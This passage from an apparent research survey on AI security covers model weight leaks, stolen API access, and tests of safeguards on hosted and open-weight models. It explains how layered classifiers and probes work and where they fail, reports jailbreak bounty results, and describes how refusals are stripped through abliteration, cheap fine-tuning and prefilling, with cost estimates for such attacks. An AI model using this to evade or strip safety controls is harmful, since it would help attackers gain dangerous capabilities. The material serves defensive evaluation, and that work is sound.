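No reported cyberattacks followed. A member told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Anthropic, which would hold the logs, had not published any that could confirm this account. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no direct evidence of this. He was more persuasive about how widely the model was exposed, estimating that thousands of employees at the roughly 40 companies with access could probably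 use it.

Criminals also steal access to models for money. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMJacking", in which intruders take over a company's account with a model provider and resell access to it. Google's security teams saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The model's refusals and the host's classifiers still apply to a buyer of stolen access. But identity checks don't stop the buyer, because the account belongs to a real customer, and banning the account penalizes that customer. Cancelling the stolen credentials is an easy way to end a theft, but it doesn't prevent further thefts.

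### Guessed architecture: OpenMythos

Later in April, the developer Kye Gomez published OpenMythos, which contains nothing from Anthropic despite its name. Its disclaimer describes it as a theoretical reconstruction based on public research and speculation. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released no technical paper on Claude Mythos's design, and *Architecture verified mythology intact* adds that the company has said nothing official about how the model works.

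Gomez's guess is that Mythos reuses its layers. A standard language model passes text through a long stack of layers, each with its own weights. In a looped model, or recurrent-depth transformer, some layers run once at the start, a middle block then runs several times with the same weights, and a few final layers produce the output. OpenMythos writes each pass through the middle block as

h₍ₜ₊₁₎ = A·hₜ + B·e + Transformer(hₜ, e)

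Here hₜ is the network's working state after t passes, and e is the encoded input, which the network receives again on every pass so that it doesn't drift from the question. A and B are learned numbers that set how much of the old state and how much of the input carry over. The last term is the layers' usual computation. If A enlarged the state even slightly on each pass, the state would soon grow out of control, so OpenMythos restricts A to values that shrink it.

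Looping is attractive because it lets a model do more computation without storing more weights. A block of 10 layers that runs eight times does as many steps as 80 separate layers, and a harder problem can get more passes. Other researchers have published evidence that this works at small scale. OpenMythos cites a looped model with 770 million parameters that matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion.

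None of this is evidence that Anthropic used the design. The project's case for it rests on Mythos's apparent strengths, such as its handling of unfamiliar problems, but other designs or better training could also explain them. The project's page includes a disclaimer but still describes one feature as "almost certainly" present in Mythos.

OpenMythos also ships no trained weights, so it is neither a leak nor a working copy of Mythos. Its downloadable package is about 42 kilobytes, whereas the weights of even a 3-billion-parameter model would take up roughly 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. The package includes settings for models of up to a trillion parameters, but not the trained models themselves. Running the example code creates a small network filled with random numbers, which produces nonsense. OpenMythos also has a script for training a 3-billion-parameter version on educational web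 pages, but someone who paid for the computing time would get a small general model that resembled Mythos at most in its layout.

A leak of Anthropic's actual methods would be far more serious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. It warns that stolen methods could save a rival years of work. Ordinary attackers would benefit only if that rival released something.

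### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could the developer repair the damage? | Did ability spread? | Did misuse follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | No | Yes, to anyone with suitable hardware | Chatbots without refusals; no serious attack publicly traced to the leak |
| Miqu weights | No | Yes, mostly among hobbyists | None publicly traced to the leak |
| Claude Code source | Partly, by changing the checks in later versions | Slightly, through the harness design | None reported in the early coverage |
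| Mythos Preview access | Yes, once Anthropic knew of it | Only to a small group, while it had access | None, by the group's own account |
| OpenMythos | There was no damage | No | No |

After their leaks, Meta and Mistral could no longer withdraw access or monitor use, just as if they had published the weights themselves. Anthropic could still do both after its two leaks, although it apparently made little use of that ability in the Mythos case until the story broke.

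More refusal training or better classifiers would not have prevented any of these leaks. According to public accounts, the people responsible didn't have to break through a developer's own defences either. Someone Meta had approved probably leaked LLaMA, a customer's employee leaked Miqu, Anthropic published the Claude Code source itself, and a contractor helped enable access to Mythos Preview. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states.

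The absence of known disasters is weak reassurance. The two models whose weights leaked had modest abilities by today's standards, and the one leak involving a dangerous model reached people who apparently meant no harm. Outsiders are not publicly known to have obtained the weights of a model with both Mythos-level hacking skills and strong built-in safeguards. Even if investigators found that a criminal had used a LLaMA model in 2024, for example, they would struggle to show that the leak contributed to the crime, because Llama 2 was free to download by then.

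These are also cases that somebody wanted to publicise or couldn't hide. The person who posted LLaMA wanted everyone to have it, and a member of the Discord group talked to a reporter. A government that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. Leaks of methods can be even harder to notice, since an employee can give away a valuable idea in conversation, at a conference or on a visible screen without copying any files.

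## Tests of safeguards on hosted models

Outsiders can learn something about a hosted model's design without a leak, because the answers it gives any customer reveal some of its structure. If knowing that structure made jailbreaks much easier, hosted models would be at risk even if their developers kept every secret.

### Recovering structure by querying

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact internal details of commercial language models this way. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

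The method relies on linear algebra. Just before a model chooses its next token, it holds a list of h numbers, the hidden state x. The final layer multiplies x by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W·x

The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts an attacker tries. Counting those directions gives h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The attacker can also recover W from the directions, but only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, a model with W·A and A⁻¹·x produces the same scores as one with W and x, so an attacker cannot distinguish them by querying.

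A later paper, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), narrows this ambiguity. Models usually normalise x before the last step, which places the hidden states on a sphere and the scores on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid narrows A to a rotation or reflection. The paper also analyses the preceding layer. If that layer has a bottleneck, the hidden states lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than h, and an attacker can detect this from the scores.

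These methods recover a model's last layer and some information about the layer before it. A large model has dozens of layers, so the attacker is still very far from a working copy. The attacker also learns nothing about classifiers or how the model was trained to refuse. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder after Carlini and colleagues told them about it.

### Whether weaknesses carry over

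An attacker might gain more from practising on a similar model. With an open-weight model, they can search for jailbreaks offline, use the model's internal workings to guide the search, and then try the results on a hosted model.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, tested whether jailbreaks developed on small open-weight chatbots also worked on hosted models. They worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time, on GPT-4 about half the time and on Claude 2 about 2% of the time. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open-weight chatbots they used, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, attackers can use a distilled model to develop jailbreaks against the original, as well as using it as a substitute.

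By contrast, the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed on the protected Claude models. But they are a weak test of whether attacks carry over from one model to another, since a determined attacker would search for better techniques.

Known jailbreak techniques work well on hosted models that rely on refusals alone. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts from published methods, their own discoveries and various ways of disguising text, then discarded those that failed even on a model with no safeguards. Of the remaining attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training. With Anthropic's external classifiers added, fewer than 5% did, even though the classifiers had not been trained on those techniques.

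Sharma and colleagues also provide some direct evidence on whether knowing the structure helps attackers. Anthropic described the system's architecture to outside testers and paid them to break it. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. No comparison group worked without the description, so the test can't measure how much it helped. The testers also had access only to the running system, whereas someone who stole the classifiers could practice attacks on them offline. That would probably help much more than knowing how the classifiers fit together.

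Knowing the layout of a hosted system does not seem to help an attacker much by itself. A technique that already works elsewhere, or a closely related model to practise on, helps more, particularly when the host relies on refusals.

### How the external safeguards work

Hosts began adding more external safeguards as their models became more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

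On a well-protected service, a dangerous request may have to get past all of these:

1. **Identity checks.** The host decides who may use which version of a model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
2. **A classifier on the prompt.** If it flags the request, the host blocks it before the model answers.
3. **The model's own refusals.** The external safeguards back these up.
4. **Probes.** These detectors monitor the model's internal activity while it writes.
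5. **A classifier on the answer.** It checks the text as the model produces it, and the host can cut the answer off partway through.
6. **Account monitoring.** The host looks for patterns of misuse across stored conversations and bans offenders.

Anthropic's classifiers are language models fine-tuned to detect forbidden content. To train them, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model that does not refuse harmful requests then wrote sample prompts and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these samples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and added a large pool of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the host can revise the constitution and train new classifiers without changing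 the main model.

After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps the text already shown, so a classifier that correctly flags a harmful answer may still do so too late to withhold useful information.

Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers because they reuse calculations the model has already made. A probe multiplies the model's internal activity by a set of learned numbers and adds up the results to get a score. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* using Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's researchers trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one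 odd word would not trigger a false alarm.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic tested an early version through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a best estimate of about 4,700.

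None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all of their reports combined.

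Missing answers matter because building a weapon takes many steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model that allows for partial answers, which makes success somewhat more likely, and they stress that the model is only illustrative. A real attacker could also fill some gaps from textbooks or another AI model.

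The version that the testers attacked was impractical as a product because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. Anthropic then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons, which refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This later version reduced the success rate of the collected jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the bounty testers never attacked it.

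People found no universal jailbreaks in the first programme, but in further tests they found four for a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, after an average of 27 hours each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that these classifiers could miss harm that was visible only in the prompt and answer together. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks each answer in the context of its prompt. They then reduced the computation this required by having a lightweight detector examine every exchange and a stronger one examine only the suspicious ones.

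The table compares four designs. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost, with the oldest design as 100 | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
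| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe design is the one Anthropic considered ready for general use. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal.

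The savings in computing are large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the probe design had been only as strong as the oldest design, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which could be partly luck. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

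Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort. So a bounty without a winner doesn't prove that nobody could win.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Because the size of the drop varied so much, Anthropic's researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

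The tests probably understate the protection in another respect, because testers could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them. A host that monitors accounts could ban a customer who made hundreds of suspicious attempts.

### How long experts need

In tests with leading companies, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

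An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on one leading system for requests about biological misuse. The same kind of test took more than seven hours on another system released six months later, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute credits such improvements in safeguards to better refusal training, real-time monitoring like Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

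The institute doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies. The 40-fold difference therefore shows how much difference good safeguards can make, but it doesn't mean the whole industry improved that much in six months. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and systems that resisted biological requests were often much weaker on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, either. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

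Seven hours is one working day for an expert, and a state or a serious criminal group could easily supply that much expert time. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also found that attacks on open-weight models were very fast, taking about as long as attacks on poorly defended hosted models. Hosting a model therefore lets its developer protect it well, but many developers don't take full advantage of this.

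Anthropic reported a stronger result for Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff found no universal jailbreak. That total isn't comparable with the institute's seven hours, because it combines many people's work and mainly concerns hacking rather than biology. Anthropic still expected somebody to find one eventually. The model went offline within days of its launch because of a much smaller finding.

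### The recall of Claude Fable 5

In the month before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should reach low-risk help inside the margin rather than the dangerous help beyond it. Anthropic also required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks.

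Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

On June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls and that it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

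The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about computer chips bound for China, but it had never used one so broadly.

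Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities were simple, already known and within reach of other public models. It warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop every leading company from releasing new ones. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for more government power, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic said it still supported such a power, but only under a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

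After two weeks of review, Anthropic published a more detailed defence. It said several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's line of downloadable models. It also said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order had not mentioned exploit code.

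The government's side is harder to assess because officials explained so little. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that an export ends up with the wrong users. A headline on Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* attributed the order to what the administration called Anthropic's "recklessness". The worry is understandable because only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Officials who saw one bypass three days after launch could reasonably worry about what another would unlock.

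Commentators disagreed about the order. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a weapon. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether the motive was national security or hostility to Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

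Anthropic had the better argument about the jailbreak's severity. It made the comparisons itself, but they involved models that others could also test, and the government published nothing to contradict them. If the comparisons are correct, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the recall denied them. But the comparisons don't rule out worse, unreported jailbreaks, and Anthropic's own tests had missed this one.

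Anthropic and the government settled the matter with a new classifier. It blocked the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't predict how it would handle a new technique. It also flagged harmless programming and debugging more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

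Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Fox Business said it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

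- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

The first criterion measures the marginal risk of a single jailbreak, so its score will fall once a downloadable model offers the same ability.

### What hosting made possible

Anthropic withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. It then added a classifier, let government testers try it, and restored Mythos 5 to some organisations before restoring Fable 5 to the public. It could also send blocked requests to a weaker model and examine a month of stored conversations for signs of misuse. It could not have done any of this with downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

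The same control also makes mistakes more harmful. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost their tools for more than two weeks over a finding that was probably minor, and defenders lost access along with attackers. With reliable identity checks, Anthropic could have excluded only the people the order named. It didn't have them, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone.

A host also cannot take back what a model has already written. If an attacker had obtained working exploit code on June 10, the recall on June 12 would only have stopped the attacker from getting more help from the model.

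Safeguards against hacking can also be hard to repair, because finding a software flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic could block more searches for flaws only by making Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers. Safeguards that work well on weapons questions may therefore not work as well on hacking.

### The pause in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Its existing models remain available.

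Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the release pause, which addresses misuse by customers, the training delay addresses theft and the model's own behaviour.

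Anthropic made the announcement less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. It therefore had reasons besides caution for the announcement. Still, Anthropic had decided that its filters weren't good enough for its next models, even though its published classifier results were among the strongest available.

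Withholding a model from the public protects it from public jailbreaks better than any classifier, but this prevents misuse only of abilities that other companies don't yet offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. The overall risk to the public depends on the choices of every developer with a sufficiently capable model. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival releases a comparable model with weaker filters while the first is withheld, attackers can use the rival's model without waiting for an open-weight imitation.

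## Tests of safeguards built into open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, protection against misuse depends entirely on what the developer trained into the model or kept out of it. Most open-weight models rely on trained refusals, which people with the weights can usually remove in an afternoon.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests near the end, with far less data. As Casper and colleagues note, knowledge is hard to remove from a model once learned, and refusal training isn't designed to remove it. An attacker therefore only has to undo the model's tendency to refuse.

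Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, but if it starts to comply instead, it tends to keep complying.

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal depended largely on one direction in that space in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction made the models mostly stop refusing, with little loss of general ability. Hobbyists call this "abliteration", and it needs no harmful training data. It is now common enough that *Guardrails Under Test*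 (2026), a feature in the West Point counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, has "the open-weight 'abliteration' problem" in its subtitle.

Fine-tuning also works, and the published costs are low:

- In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They didn't even have the weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service.
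- The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 on the largest Llama 2 chatbot, which has 70 billion parameters. Afterwards it refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.
- In 2024, Volkov's *Badllama 3* reported doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single processor.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost $1,200, more than any of these, probably because the model is several times larger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with Z.ai, cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

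Size gives the largest models some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, just loading it would take 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning it would take more. Tse and colleagues conclude that tampering with frontier models is mainly feasible for well-resourced attackers. But Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that somebody has already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, so most attackers who want a popular model without refusals only have to find and download a modified copy.

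### Training a model to resist tampering

Since fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, a developer could try to train a model whose refusals survive it. The best-known attempt is tamper-resistant training, or TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). TAR aims to produce a model that still refuses after an attacker has modified it, whereas ordinary refusal training only targets the model's behavior before any tampering.

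The training therefore has two levels, an attack inside a defence:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have produced a less harmful copy.
4. At the same time, the developer penalises the original for getting worse at ordinary text.
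5. The cycle repeats with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

average over attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λ·R(θ)

Here a(θ) is the set of weights that attack a produces when it starts from θ, and H measures how harmful the attacked model is. R measures the damage to ordinary ability, and λ sets how much that damage counts. R combines the model's error in predicting harmless text with the distance between its internal activity and that of the model before the treatment. Without R, the developer could make H small by damaging the model so badly that it couldn't write sentences of any kind.

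The weak point is the limited set of simulated attacks. Each one adds to the developer's training time, so they are few and short, whereas a real attacker can train for longer or with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps and found it far more durable than earlier defences. Soon afterwards, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that small changes to the attacker's set-up could defeat TAR.

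A newer defence, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general ability. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its errors on the examples. SEAM prepares the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is, as nearly as possible, the opposite of the direction that improves ordinary ones. Each step of an attacker's fine-tuning should then make the model's ordinary answers worse.

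Both defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested attacks that don't use fine-tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They applied TAR and SEAM to small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then used abliteration, which involves no training for the defences to resist. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer so that it begins by complying.

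The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three standard sets of harmful requests. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM added | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR added | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

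SEAM hardly helped, because its defense is triggered by fine-tuning and abliteration doesn't trigger it. TAR did better, but it's unclear by how much. A second table in the same paper gives higher figures for TAR after what appears to be the same attack: 77% on HarmBench and 68% on AdvBench. If those figures are right, TAR made the attack less successful on two of the three tests but didn't stop it.

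Prefilling alone usually raised the rate by less than 10 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter models. It worked better on smaller ones. Combined with abliteration, it raised the rate for a 3-billion-parameter SEAM model from 3% to 80%.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of abliteration on each request and counted a success if any version worked. But an attacker who first checked which versions worked best on a separate set of requests could get nearly the same result with far fewer. Against SEAM on AdvBench, the single best version succeeded 84% of the time and the best five together 95%. The scoring was also limited, because a second model judged only whether each answer was harmful, not whether it was correct or useful to a criminal. An 8-billion-parameter model is likely to get a lot wrong about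 weapons even when it doesn't refuse to answer.

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks simulated during training. This cut the success rates of abliteration and prefilling by 10% to 20%, a modest gain given that the defence was designed with these attacks in mind. As with TAR, an attacker can still choose a method that wasn't included in training. They also found that the defences tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions, which gives developers competing for users a reason to leave them out.

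### Hiding knowledge and removing it

TAR and SEAM, as Kuo and colleagues tested them, protect the model's refusals. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who gets past the refusals can access all of it. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself by training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous virology, while doing as well as before on everything else.

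However, a model may do badly on a test either because the knowledge is gone or because it has learned not to use knowledge it still has. The difference may hardly matter for a hosted model, but it matters a great deal once attackers have the weights, because they can look for whatever is suppressing the knowledge.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger developed a way to tell whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They chose unrelated facts, so that knowing some wouldn't help anyone guess the rest. After applying unlearning to all of them, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. If the model could then answer questions about facts it hadn't been retaught, those facts must have still been in the weights. With the unlearning methods of the time, retraining recovered 88% of the model's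 original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, which showed that most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

Very little fine-tuning can recover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden. One prominent method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on just 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous subject brought back most of what RMU had suppressed. The examples couldn't have taught the model anything dangerous, so they must have worked by undoing the disruption.

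A more thorough approach is to train a second model on the unlearned model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that the second model picks up the first one's behavior but not the knowledge still hidden in its weights. In their experiments, partly scrambling a model's weights and then retraining it this way made the unlearning almost as durable as if the model had never been trained on the unwanted data. The drawback is that the developer has to repeat a large part of the training.

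### Leaving dangerous text out

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the main test of this approach. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering documents on dangerous biology out of the training text. The filter ran a quick check on every document and a closer one on any that looked suspicious. It used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, Casper and colleagues report, though it also removed many harmless documents.

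The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. The natural explanation is that the attacker had to teach the models the subject from scratch, but a later paper disputes this explanation.

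O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models can still use the missing information if a user puts it in the prompt, which is a serious gap. Filtering removed facts about one subject but left intact the model's ability to read, combine and apply facts, because the model needs that ability for other tasks. A user can therefore quickly supply what was filtered out by pasting in a technical paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

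How much protection is left depends on how hard the text is to find, and it is smallest for information on the first page of search results. Filtering hardly hinders an expert who knows which papers matter. A novice may not know what to search for or which of two conflicting sources to believe, and a model that lacks the background can't give much guidance. Filtering is therefore probably most effective against the people developers worry about in biology, novices who would become a threat with a good tutor.

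### What ten thousand steps cost

Results like "withstood 10,000 steps" sound formidable, but a step of fine-tuning is a small amount of work. A standard estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A high-end AI processor such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so the attack takes one processor between eight and nine hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $22. If the work divided perfectly, an attacker could rent 64 processors and finish in about eight minutes for the same total cost.

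An attack on TAR would cost even less. If each of 5,000 steps uses eight examples of 500 tokens, the attack covers 20 million tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter model, that takes one processor 40 minutes and costs less than $2.

A defence can thus survive thousands of training steps and still have been tested only against an attacker who spent very little, which is a good reason not to treat step counts as a measure of security. The filtered models withstood a $22 attack, so breaking them would cost more, though how much more is unknown. The $22 also leaves out the work of collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text, the expertise needed to judge whether the training is working, and the cost of failed runs.

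For the same number of tokens, the computing cost of the attack rises in proportion to the model's size. Attacking a model with 690 billion parameters would cost about $2,200 in computing, and more in practice because the processors have to work together. Even that is small next to the millions that a state or a large criminal group could spend. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so reteaching them could take fewer tokens and cost less than this estimate. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

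### OpenAI's attack on its own model

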